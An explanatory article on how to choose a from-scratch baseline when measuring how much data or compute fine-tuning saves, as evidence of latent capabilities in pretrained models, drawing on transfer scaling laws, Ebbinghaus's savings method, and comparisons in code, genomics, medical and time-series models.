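# Choosing the from-scratch baseline for measuring what fine-tuning saves

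## What does a fine-tuning savings comparison measure, and why does it need a fresh model?

A fine-tuning savings comparison tests whether a trained neural network has a latent capability, meaning one that its weights support but that prompting alone does not bring out. The tester trains the network a little further on examples of the task and records how much data or computation it needs to reach a chosen level of performance. The tester then trains a fresh network, which starts from random weights, to the same level and compares the two amounts. If the trained network needs a hundredth of what the fresh one needs, its existing weights already provided much of what the task requires.

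People who assess AI systems for safety have a practical reason to ask whether fine-tuning brings out a capability the model already had or teaches it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a theoretical paper on what fine-tuning teaches a model, treats this distinction as essential to capability evaluation. A model that fails a test of designing toxic molecules, for example, may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not show it. If it has the knowledge, anyone who holds the weights might bring the capability out with little fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, notes that safeguards are easier to remove from models whose weights the public can download.

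### Training, loss and compute

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Most of the network's parameters are weights, and N is the number of parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next.

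Developers train such a model in stages. Pretraining uses a very large and varied collection of text, takes weeks or months, and produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. A fresh model has had neither and starts from random weights.

The usual measure of a language model's mistakes is its loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/2,048 gives a loss of 11 bits. Test loss is the average loss over examples that the model never saw in training. A savings comparison sets a target level, either a test loss or a task score such as the share of problems solved, and compares the resources that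 the fine-tuned model and the model trained from scratch each needed to reach it.

For the cost in computation there is a simple approximation. A network spends about two arithmetic operations per parameter on each token when it makes a prediction and about four more when it works out how to adjust its weights, so training compute C, in floating-point operations, is roughly 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to companies that must report their training compute. In one worked example the European Commission takes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

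C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² operations.

By the same formula, fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/330,000 of the compute used in the original training. D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. Another model in the Commission's list made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion. Measuring the same run by data and by compute can therefore lead to different conclusions.

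### Why success after fine-tuning settles little

Enough training can give a network almost any behaviour. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gave an early demonstration with image classifiers. The researchers replaced the labels on a set of training pictures with random ones and kept the training settings the same, and the networks still learned every label. On new pictures, they were wrong 90% of the time, the same error rate as random guessing among ten classes.

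Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, did something similar with pretrained language models. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a network whose own weights stay fixed, to reproduce sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, none of which the model could have learned in pretraining. An adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters, stored 98% of the bits in 800 such sequences within 16,000 training steps.

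Measuring the target level on unseen examples guards against plain memorisation. In the experiments on the smallest network, Tan and colleagues also scored random sequences that the adapters had not been trained on, and found under 0.25 bits stored per sequence. But using unseen examples does not guard against the model learning the task itself during fine-tuning. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that minimising the fine-tuning loss only makes the demonstrated answers more likely, regardless of where they came from. If a stronger model or a search procedure produced those answers, they can contain behaviour that the base model would rarely or never have produced. Li and Liu conclude that a performance gain alone does not show whether training drew out a capability or created one.

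Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* adapts an old philosophical analysis of human abilities to explain what it means for a model to already have a capability. Roughly, a model can do a task if "trying" would reliably lead to success. Their definition doesn't assume that models have intentions. It requires that, under some set of background conditions (a prompt format, a way of sampling the output), the model's output reliably succeeds at the task whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. For addition, the test of "trying" is whether the answer changes when the numbers change but stays the same when only the wording changes. A model told to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asked for 23 + 34, gives the right answer but fails this test.

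On this account, a model can keep a capability while rarely displaying it. Harding and Sharadin give the example of training on human preferences, which makes models much less likely to attempt harmful tasks but, they argue, does little to change what would happen if they tried. They observe that further fine-tuning easily undoes the effect.

Harding and Sharadin are more cautious about fine-tuning as a method of testing. They identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so fine-tuning produces a different model, and the old model may not be able to do what the new one can. In a footnote, they allow that if a model needs very little compute to acquire a behaviour, for example relative to its original training compute, this is "indirect evidence" that it already had the ability. Limited fine-tuning might then replace a long search through prompts, and the compute it takes might be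 a proxy for how hard the capability is to elicit.

Pretraining takes so much compute that almost any fine-tuning looks small beside it, which makes it a poor baseline. The Qwen run above processed about 65 million tokens (16,000 steps of 64 sequences of 64 tokens). The smallest language model in the European Commission's list, with 600 million parameters, was originally trained on 36 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning a model like that on 65 million tokens takes about two millionths of the compute used in its original training, so by this standard a model would get credit for having known a list of random tokens in advance. Harding and Sharadin would presumably answer that a capability has to extend to unseen queries. That requirement rules out the random tokens, but a simple skill that any network can learn from a few million tokens would still pass. The comparison also needs to include how much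 training a network with no pretraining would need to do the same job.

Tan and colleagues ran something close to that comparison. They attached the same kind of adapter to a 2.2-million-parameter network pretrained on Wikipedia text and to a copy with random weights, then trained both adapters on random sequences for the same number of steps. The adapter stored 2.80 bits per trainable parameter on the pretrained network and 0.71 on the random one. It stored less on the random network because that network's output scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. Once the researchers added a single trainable number to multiply the scores, the random network reached 3.23 bits and the pretrained one 2.96.

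This experiment measured storage after a fixed amount of training, whereas a savings comparison measures how much training is needed to reach a fixed level. The random network's own weights also stayed frozen. Even so, the experiment shows both why a fresh model is needed and why fresh models should be treated with suspicion. A sound comparison correctly showed that pretraining contributes nothing to storing noise, but a comparison with one small defect was wrong by a factor of four.

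### The savings ratio and its ancestor

The savings ratio puts the comparison into one number. It is what the fresh model needs to reach the target level divided by what fine-tuning needs:

- savings in data = task examples (or tokens) the fresh model needs ÷ task examples fine-tuning needs
- savings in compute = C for the fresh model ÷ C for fine-tuning

A ratio of 1 means the earlier training didn't help, and a ratio below 1 means it hurt. When the fresh model is the same size as the fine-tuned one, the difference between their data requirements is called effective data transferred.

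Some independent evidence suggests that learning speed carries this kind of information. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a language model as it learned to match medical terms to their identifier codes, and treated learning as a rate rather than a yes-or-no result. The rates depended partly on latent knowledge in the pretrained model. Two fine-tuned models can also reach similar accuracy by quite different paths, which can't be seen from the final score alone. But the study compared facts with one another inside pretrained models, so it did not measure how fast a network with no relevant knowledge would have learned them.

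The idea of measuring what a learner retains by how much work it saves is much older than neural networks. Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, published in 1885, reported experiments in which he learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited, and then relearned them to the same standard. A list he could no longer recite might still take less time to learn again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, write his score as

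Q = (L − Lₜ) / L,

where L is the original learning time and Lₜ the relearning time after a delay t. If relearning takes half as long, Q is 0.5; if it takes just as long, Q is 0. Since the savings ratio corresponds to L / Lₜ, the two are the same measurement on different scales: Q = 1 − 1/ratio. After 24 hours Ebbinghaus saved 33.7% of the work, a ratio of about 1.5. A ratio of 100 would be a Q of 0.99.

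Ebbinghaus's method also resembles the fine-tuning comparison in its details. His target level was two errorless recitations. He also had to decide which time to count, and he subtracted 85 seconds from the original time in each test because he had spent them reciting rather than learning.

Ebbinghaus timed the original learning, L, himself, with the same learner and the same list. No one has such a measurement for a pretrained model. If the model learned the capability at all, it did so somewhere among trillions of tokens, along with everything else it learned, and no one can tell how much of that training went to this one skill. The fresh model is a reconstruction of the missing L, and whoever builds it has to decide what it should look like.

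Two old concerns about savings scores also apply to neural networks. Murre and Chessa prove that the score does not depend on how strict the learning criterion is, but only if learning is linear in time; otherwise savings of different sizes are not properly comparable. Neural networks do not learn linearly. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, doubling the training from 16,000 to 32,000 steps added 5 to 17% to what the adapters and the fully fine-tuned network stored, while doubling it from 128,000 to 256,000 steps added only 2 to 7%. A savings ratio can therefore change with the target level, and it means little without a stated target. The other concern is that practice makes people faster at learning syllables in general, which is why Ebbinghaus trained himself for a long time before he began collecting data. A pretrained network may likewise learn a new task quickly because pretraining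 made it better at learning from text in general, even if it has no trace of the particular capability.

### What has to be settled before the ratio means anything

Suppose a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters reaches the target after fine-tuning on 1 million tokens, and two fresh models reach it too. The figures below are invented, and every model sees each token once.

| Route to the target | Parameters | Task tokens | Compute | Savings in data | Savings in compute |
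| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tune the pretrained model | 1 billion | 1 million | 6 × 10¹⁵ | | |
| Train a fresh copy of the same network | 1 billion | 40 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 40 | 40 |
| Train a small fresh network | 50 million | 100 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 100 | 5 |

The saving is 5, 40 or 100 even though the pretrained model and its fine-tuning run are the same in every comparison. Besides the fresh model's architecture and parameter count, the tester has to choose its training data, which might be the task examples alone or might include general text with the relevant material removed. The tester also has to set a training budget and choose the settings with some care, because a badly trained fresh model makes the fine-tuned one look better than it is. Finally, the tester has to decide which resources to count, including whether to count those used in pretraining.

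These choices depend on what the comparison is for. A tester may, for example, want to know what these particular weights contribute. That requires two runs that differ only in their starting weights, so the copy of the same network is the natural comparator, and the answer in the example is 40. This question is the closest to latent capability, but because of the practice effect, the 40 may reflect general readiness as well as the skill in question.

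A tester may instead want to know how hard the task is to learn. The baseline then doesn't need to use the pretrained model's architecture, and a small network designed for the task may give a better estimate. If such a network learns the task from little data, quick success in fine-tuning is unsurprising and only weak evidence of a latent ability in the pretrained model. Harding and Sharadin suggest using the compute that fine-tuning takes as a proxy for how hard an ability is to elicit. This proxy doesn't separate the difficulty of the task from the contribution of the pretrained weights, because a low figure can mean either a well-prepared model or an easy task.

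An engineer choosing a method usually wants to know which route takes less training overall. If the 20 billion tokens of pretraining in the example are counted, the fine-tuning route takes about 4,000 times as much training as the small fresh network. If a pretrained model is already available for free, fine-tuning takes only a fifth as much. The answer depends on whether someone else has already done the pretraining, so it can reverse even when the models are the same.

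## What does a fresh copy of the same network show?

In a same-network comparison, the fresh model has the same architecture as the pretrained one but starts from random weights, and both are trained and tested in the same way. If the pretrained network needs less data to reach the target level, the tester can attribute the difference to its starting weights.

Comparing two different networks doesn't allow that inference, because the architecture might account for some of the gap. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) separates the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. The researchers trained two quite different image classifiers from random weights, and these reached 88.0% and 87.8% accuracy. The second, ViT-B/16, reached 90.5% when it started from pretrained weights. Pretraining therefore raised this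 network's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, while the choice of architecture made a difference of about 0.2 points. The fresh networks also had a longer training schedule, so the gap probably doesn't come from stopping them too early.

Keeping the size fixed also simplifies the compute comparison. N is the same for both models in C ≈ 6ND, so it cancels, and the compute savings are the ratio of tokens processed, counting repeats.

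### From English to Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, set the pattern for this kind of measurement. They worked at OpenAI with transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and their target was code in the programming language Python. They trained models in three ways:

- on Python alone, from random weights
- on English text (web pages, Wikipedia and books), then on Python
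- on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, then on Python

The model sizes and the amounts of Python each spanned four orders of magnitude. The researchers trained each model until its performance stopped improving, then measured its loss on held-out Python.

Three quantities, all measured in characters of Python, describe the result. D_F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning dataset. D_E, the total effective data, is the amount a fresh model of the same size would need to reach the same loss as the fine-tuned one. D_T, the effective data transferred, is D_E − D_F. The savings ratio in data is D_E / D_F, or 1 + D_T / D_F.

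When Python was scarce, a simple formula described the results well:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

Here N leaves out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Since β was the same in both rows, Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends only on the architecture and the target. They read α as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the target, with a smaller value meaning closer.

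Take a network with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38
≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774
≈ 142 million characters

D_T / D_F ≈ 142 million / 300,000 ≈ 475

According to the formula, pretraining multiplied the Python data by about 475. But when Hernandez and colleagues use the same case to illustrate their definitions, they put D_T at about 1,000 times D_F. They read the 1,000 from the curves for one model size, whereas the formula smooths over models of many sizes. The two figures differ by a factor of two even though the baseline was the same. That difference is small on a chart that covers several orders of magnitude, but it is a large uncertainty in a savings ratio.

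There are other reasons to treat the number as approximate. The researchers took their settings from earlier work on training language models from scratch and tried only a handful of other learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights). On small datasets, training ended during the warm-up, the opening phase when the learning rate climbs to its full value. The full warm-up was 3,000 steps of 256 × 2,048 tokens, or about 1.6 billion tokens, while the smallest dataset had 100,000 tokens, which is probably about the size of the dataset in the worked case. The researchers also failed to find a formula that fitted the fresh models' losses well, so they had no general equation to compare with the one for transfer.

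Even if the true figure is nearer 475 than 1,000, it is a striking saving for a network pretrained on English text. That text contained no Python apart from stray snippets, which by the researchers' own check explain only a minority of the transfer. The same calculation gives about 1,800 with the second row of coefficients, where half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages. A ratio in the hundreds can therefore reflect general skill with text and familiarity with related languages, even if the model had not yet learned the target skill.

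### One model, many ratios

The formula also implies that a pretrained model has no single savings ratio. Dividing D_T by D_F gives

D_T / D_F = k · N^β / (D_F)^(1−α)

so the multiplier grows with the size of the network and shrinks as the fine-tuning dataset grows. For models pretrained on text, the fitted values give these multipliers:

| Parameters | 300,000 characters of Python | 3 million characters of Python |
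| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 million | 198 | 30 |
| 40 million | 475 | 72 |
| 400 million | 1,140 | 172 |

Ten times as much fine-tuning data cuts the multiplier by a factor of 6.6, even though the pretrained model is the same. The fine-tuned model reaches a lower loss, which sets a stricter target for the fresh one. D_T changes much less, rising from 142 million to 215 million characters for the 40-million-parameter network. Pretraining on text is worth a fairly stable amount of Python, and the multiplier falls mainly because D_T is divided by a larger D_F. Reporting D_T and D_F separately is more informative than reporting only their ratio.

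The ratio means little when D_F is very small. Hernandez and colleagues extended their formula to a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) fine-tuned on a single character. They estimated that text pretraining would be worth 370 million characters of Python, a savings ratio of about 370 million. They call the calculation speculative because it goes two orders of magnitude beyond their largest model and five below their smallest dataset.

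Size has this effect because fresh and pretrained models use scarce data differently. With a fixed, small amount of Python, fresh models stopped improving as their size increased, while pretrained models kept getting better. A large fresh network was therefore no better than a smaller one, which is one reason that comparing networks of equal size may be unfair.

Outside Python, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the same kind of formula to transformers that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They pretrained the networks to recognise six diagnoses, fine-tuned them on six other tasks, and compared them with randomly initialised counterparts. Fine-tuning saved data on all six tasks, but the exponent on N was negative for each, so smaller networks had larger relative savings.

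The exponent on D_F was also larger for tasks closer to pretraining, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had taken a small exponent as the sign of closeness. The exponent was 0.42 for detecting structural heart disease, a task far from the pretraining diagnoses, and between 1.78 and 2.59 for three closely related tasks. An exponent above 1 means that the multiplier rises with more fine-tuning data. At 1.78, ten times the data would make the multiplier six times as large.

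These networks learned from labelled diagnoses rather than by predicting text. Li and colleagues found that the larger ones overfitted their pretraining data, which may help to explain why the exponent on N is negative. Hernandez and colleagues had warned that they had tested only one target and no supervised learning. The idea of effective data applies in other fields, though apparently not with the same fitted exponents.

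### When the fresh copy wins

The pretrained network's advantage shrinks as the task data grows. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports on models that predict energies and forces in materials. A pretrained model given 1,000 high-quality data points outperformed a model trained from scratch on more than 10,000, a more than tenfold saving in data. If both trend lines stay straight, the advantage would disappear at about 317,000 data points for forces and 720,000 for energies.

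In the Python experiments, some fresh models overtook the pretrained ones. Networks with 1 million parameters did better from scratch once the dataset exceeded about 100 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues call this effect "ossification." Pretraining may set the weights in a way that makes them adapt less well to the new data.

D(N) is the amount of Python that brings a model of size N to within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. The formula for D_T works when data is scarce, meaning below a tenth of D(N). Near D(N), pretraining reduced the effective data of the small models. Some of them failed to match their fresh copies even with 10 or 100 times D(N), so no amount of fine-tuning data in the experiment brought them to the fresh model's loss. The formula can't describe this because it always gives a positive D_T, and here D_T is negative.

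Measurements of D_T are least reliable in this range. The loss curves for large datasets nearly overlap, so a tiny change in loss can produce a large change in the estimated amount of data. This affects the evidence for ossification less, because it depends on which model has the lower loss, not on converting losses into characters. But the lack of tuning could also affect that evidence. The researchers liken pretraining here to a particularly bad starting point, and say that better settings might let a network recover from it and that large models might behave differently.

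Later evidence suggests that size alone doesn't remove the effect. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual language models, compared pairs of 2-billion-parameter networks in eight languages. One network in each pair started from a model pretrained on many languages, and the other started fresh. The pretrained network was better at first, but the fresh one overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers don't explain the crossover. Few people testing a specific capability will have that much task data, so the scarce-data results matter more for them.

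Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, put a formula to the underlying slowdown. In over 450 training runs, they varied the number of tokens in a first stage of pretraining, D₁, and in a second stage, D₂. One version of the second stage trained the same network on code or mathematics. The final loss followed

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. More first-stage training lowers the loss at the start of the second stage. It also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each further token of new data helps less. The formula predicts that a lightly pretrained model will eventually overtake a heavily pretrained one, but when Liew and Kato trained small models for long enough to check, the differences were too noisy to settle it.

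*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports a related effect in a 1-billion-parameter model. As pretraining went on, the model kept improving before fine-tuning, but its performance after fine-tuning got worse. The experiment compared pretrained models with one another, not with a fresh copy. Still, the results imply that a savings ratio can depend on the length of pretraining, even if the architecture, task and fresh baseline stay the same.

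### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did, and asked how much pretraining could ever help with a given target. He used a formula from an earlier study of image models:

L(p, f) = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

L is the loss on the target data, p is the amount of pretraining, and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. The constants are fitted separately for each target, and α and β here are not the exponents in the formula for D_T. As p grows without limit, the first term goes to zero and the loss approaches G · f^(−β) + E. G is the transfer gap, which scales the part of the loss that only fine-tuning data can reduce. When G is large, more pretraining soon stops helping.

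Barnett took 15 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. He fine-tuned each checkpoint on five kinds of data, at 10 dataset sizes from 10 to 1,100 tokens, for a total of 750 runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Fine-tuning exponent β | Irreducible loss E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented biographies from a fantasy world | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
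| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Company emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 |

The cat genome has a surprisingly small gap for data so unlike English. Barnett attributes this to its high irreducible loss, meaning that the sequence has little structure for the model to learn, even with fine-tuning. He expects random digits to show high transfer for the same reason. A small gap can therefore mean either that pretraining covered the target well or that the target contains little to learn.

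It is tempting to derive a savings ratio from this formula by setting pretraining to zero and asking how much fine-tuning data would then give the same loss. Barnett sketches that calculation but prefers to work with the loss directly. The fitted numbers show why the shortcut fails. For the invented biographies, A is 284.8, and with no pretraining the first term is simply A. The predicted loss of a fresh network trained on 1,100 tokens is then

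(284.8 + 2.6) × 1,100^(−0.123) + 0.5 ≈ 122.

A network that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11 in the same natural-log units. The shortcut then gives a savings ratio above 10¹⁶. The least-trained checkpoint in the study had already seen 537 million tokens, so no run constrained the formula near zero tokens. The formula describes differences among pretrained models, so a tester who wants to know what a fresh copy would do still has to train one.

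Liew and Kato compared the same form with their own, in which the two stages of training interact. When a pretrained model went on to train on code, the form without the interaction had a typical prediction error of 0.0022, compared with 0.0016 for theirs. For mathematics the errors were 0.0033 and 0.0017. Barnett's runs used at most 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data, while Liew and Kato's used far more, so the interaction may not show at his scale.

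### Same-size comparisons with few labels

Many practical tasks have only a few hundred labelled examples. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) made a same-network comparison under those conditions in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*. They used hospital records of diagnoses and prescriptions for 2.3 million patients, setting aside 70% of the patients for pretraining. They pretrained transformers of five sizes, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, to fill in hidden entries in those patients' records. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each one to predict four events within the coming year: a diagnosis of high blood pressure, a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, and a first prescription for each of two drugs.

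Each fine-tuning set had 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients. Every pretrained network had a fresh counterpart with the same architecture. The researchers drew three samples of patients and gave the fresh networks three sets of random starting weights, so that the result would not depend on a single random start. They scored the models partly by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds the few patients who have the event without raising many false alarms.

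The pretrained networks generally scored higher, though pretraining had no clear benefit for some combinations of size, task and label count. More labels improved the scores on every task and at every size. The advantage of pretraining was clearer in the precision-recall score than in the other measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Whether a fresh copy looks nearly as good as the pretrained network can therefore depend on which score defines the target level.

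Scores at a fixed number of labels still have to be converted into a savings ratio. With 100, 500 and 1,000 patients, the largest ratio the experiment could establish is 10. *DARWIN* (2026), for example, tests a model for ocean data. The model's pretrained encoder, the part of the network that turns raw data into features, predicted chlorophyll levels with an average error of 0.066 milligrams per cubic metre after training on 10% of the examples. The same encoder with random starting weights had an error of 0.070 after training on all of them. To reach an error of 0.070, the pretrained encoder therefore needed at most a tenth as many examples, a savings ratio of at least 10.

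The medical comparison also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the starting weights. Aratake and colleagues list a single set of fine-tuning settings, with a learning rate of 0.00001. For the 11-million-parameter network, pretraining from random weights had worked best at ten times that rate. With 100 patients in batches of 8 and at most 20 passes, a network gets no more than 260 updates. Using the same settings for both networks can therefore favour the pretrained one, which may need only small adjustments, over a fresh one, which has to learn everything in those 260 small steps.

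*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared fresh and pretrained copies of LUNA, a model for recordings of brain activity, under two learning-rate settings. When the fresh network had a learning rate ten times as high as the pretrained one, it scored an AUROC of 0.935, against 0.663 for the pretrained network. When both used the same, lower rate, the scores were 0.947 and 0.763. The fresh network scored higher both times, but the gap was about a third smaller when the rates matched.

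## May the fresh model have a different architecture or size?

Developers choose a pretrained model's architecture and size to suit billions or trillions of tokens. The same network may learn poorly from a few thousand labelled examples. If so, a fresh copy needs more data than the task requires, which makes the savings ratio too high. A free-choice baseline avoids this by using whatever architecture and size learn the task best, but it no longer isolates the contribution of the starting weights.

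Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, ran both comparisons on the same tasks. Their pretrained model was DNABERT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters that had learned to fill in hidden pieces of DNA from 135 species. They fine-tuned it on 28 datasets and trained a fresh copy on the same data. They also trained two convolutional networks, ConvNova (designed for DNA) and U-Net (from medical imaging), from random weights. These networks slide small filters along their input, so they can detect a short pattern wherever it occurs. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect.

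| Task (number of datasets) | DNABERT-2, pretrained | DNABERT-2, fresh copy | ConvNova, fresh | U-Net, fresh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splice sites (1) | 84.99 | 55.53 | 86.44 | 84.77 |
| Promoters (6) | 77.37 | 54.29 | 74.09 | 81.20 |
| Histone marks (10) | 55.98 | 42.27 | 54.98 | 47.11 |
| Protein binding, human (5) | 70.11 | 32.88 | 47.22 | 43.89 |
| Protein binding, mouse (5) | 68.40 | 50.19 | 66.31 | 56.23 |
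| Virus variants (1) | 71.02 | 67.90 | 67.89 | 65.02 |
| All 28 | 66.88 | 45.97 | 61.30 | 57.45 |

The pretrained model leads its fresh copy by 20.9 points and the fresh ConvNova by 5.6, so changing the architecture removes nearly three quarters of the gap. On splice sites, ConvNova matched the pretrained model with the same training data, so the savings ratio in data is at most 1 with ConvNova as the baseline. The fresh copy stayed well below the pretrained model there, so with it as the baseline the ratio is above 1 by an unknown amount.

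Karpinsky and colleagues also pretrained ConvNova on the same DNA, and it averaged 61.08, against 61.30 from scratch. Pretraining therefore raised the average score by 20.9 points for DNABERT-2 but did not raise it for ConvNova. A likely explanation is that much of what DNABERT-2 gained from pretraining was a sensitivity to short local patterns, which a convolutional network has from the start. The virus results fit this explanation, since that dataset is the largest, with over 70,000 sequences, and the fresh copy came within 3.1 points of the pretrained model. But the virus sequences are also the longest, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the small gap.

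### Searching for a better fresh network

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, made the free-choice comparison on more than fifty tasks in genomics, satellite imaging and time series. Their opponents were foundation models, meaning large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. For genomics and satellite images they automated the choice of network:

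1. Start from a standard convolutional network, either a wide ResNet or, for genomics, also a U-Net.
2. Let a search program pick each layer's kernel size (how many positions a filter covers) and dilation rate (how far apart those positions are).
3. Try 200 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and drop the weak ones early.
4. Train the resulting network fully, and keep whichever starting design does best on held-out validation data.

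No step uses data from outside the task. On a set of 18 genomics tasks, the searched networks had the highest average score.

| Model | Parameters | DNA letters in pretraining | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searched convolutional networks | up to 10.5 million | none | 0.761 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| HyenaDNA-1K | 1.6 million | 3.2 billion | 0.708 |
| NT-Multispecies | 500 million | 174 billion | 0.700 |
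| Wide ResNet without the search | 2.0 million | none | 0.694 |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 32.5 billion | 0.680 |
| U-Net without the search | 4.5 million | none | 0.680 |

The outcome depended on the search. Without it, four of the ten pretrained models scored higher than the wide ResNet. A single standard network is also a risky baseline. On one splice-site task, the wide ResNet scored 0.457 and the U-Net scored 0.955.

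The models rank differently on different tasks, which the overall average doesn't show. On the ten histone tasks, the searched networks averaged 0.694 and Caduceus-PH 0.635. On the other eight, NT-Multispecies averaged 0.858 and the searched networks 0.846. *GENEB*, which compared 40 genomic models on 100 tasks, also found that overall rankings are unstable. For a test of one capability, the result on the relevant task matters more than the average.

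On nine satellite datasets, the searched networks averaged 77.85, just under the 78.80 of DOFA-Large, a pretrained model with about ten times as many parameters. In time-series forecasting the search was not competitive, and Xu and colleagues turned to something much simpler. Linear autoregression predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last L values:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = a₀ + a₁xₜ + a₂xₜ₋₁ + … + a_L xₜ₋L₊₁

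With L = 512, the autoregression has 513 parameters. Its average error over 28 forecasting tasks was 0.551, compared with 0.550 for MOMENT, a foundation model with 385 million parameters. The best pretrained model, TTM, reached 0.538, so the researchers slightly overstate their result when they say autoregression matches or beats every open model. Earlier automated versions of the method performed poorly, probably because they usually used at most about five past time steps.

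Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fifth of the task data. In genomics, NT-Multispecies then scored 0.656 and the searched networks 0.595, whereas the searched networks had scored higher with the full data. If scores rise steadily with data, these results bound the savings ratio. To reach 0.656, the fresh networks need more than a fifth of the data but less than all of it, so the ratio is between 1 and 5. To reach 0.700, the pretrained model needs all the data and the fresh networks need less, so the ratio is below 1.

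### Evidence since 2024

Later work mostly supports the finding in the same fields. *Genomic Foundationless Models* compared seven DNA models with randomly initialised counterparts on 52 tasks and found the counterparts surprisingly strong. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) tested time-series classification, which Xu and colleagues had not. On 24 datasets, three methods designed for time series averaged 0.752 to 0.754, and the best of seven pretrained models averaged 0.731. The pretrained models were at some disadvantage because their weights stayed frozen and each of their scores is an average over four simple classifiers.

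Other results show where a free choice of architecture helps less. *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models* (2025), which introduced ConvNova, tested two older networks designed for specific genomic tasks. They did well on some datasets but were less consistent than the foundation models. This is compatible with the search results, since the search fits a new network to each task. In the cell-image experiment of *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, where the two fresh architectures scored almost alike, a compact pretrained network reached 90.0% accuracy, while a much larger fresh one from the same family reached 88.0%. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* reports that a fresh copy of scGPT, a model of gene activity in single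 cells, finished within 0.004 of the pretrained one, leaving almost no gap for a new architecture to close.

The largest genomic model in Xu and colleagues' comparison had 2.5 billion parameters. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) describes Evo 2, which has 40 billion and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the 2024 ranking doesn't show how a fresh network would compare with the biggest current models. But more data may not help much. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained matched sets of models on text and on DNA. Hidden DNA tokens are so hard to predict that the DNA models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, and models with the same architecture and data made different predictions.

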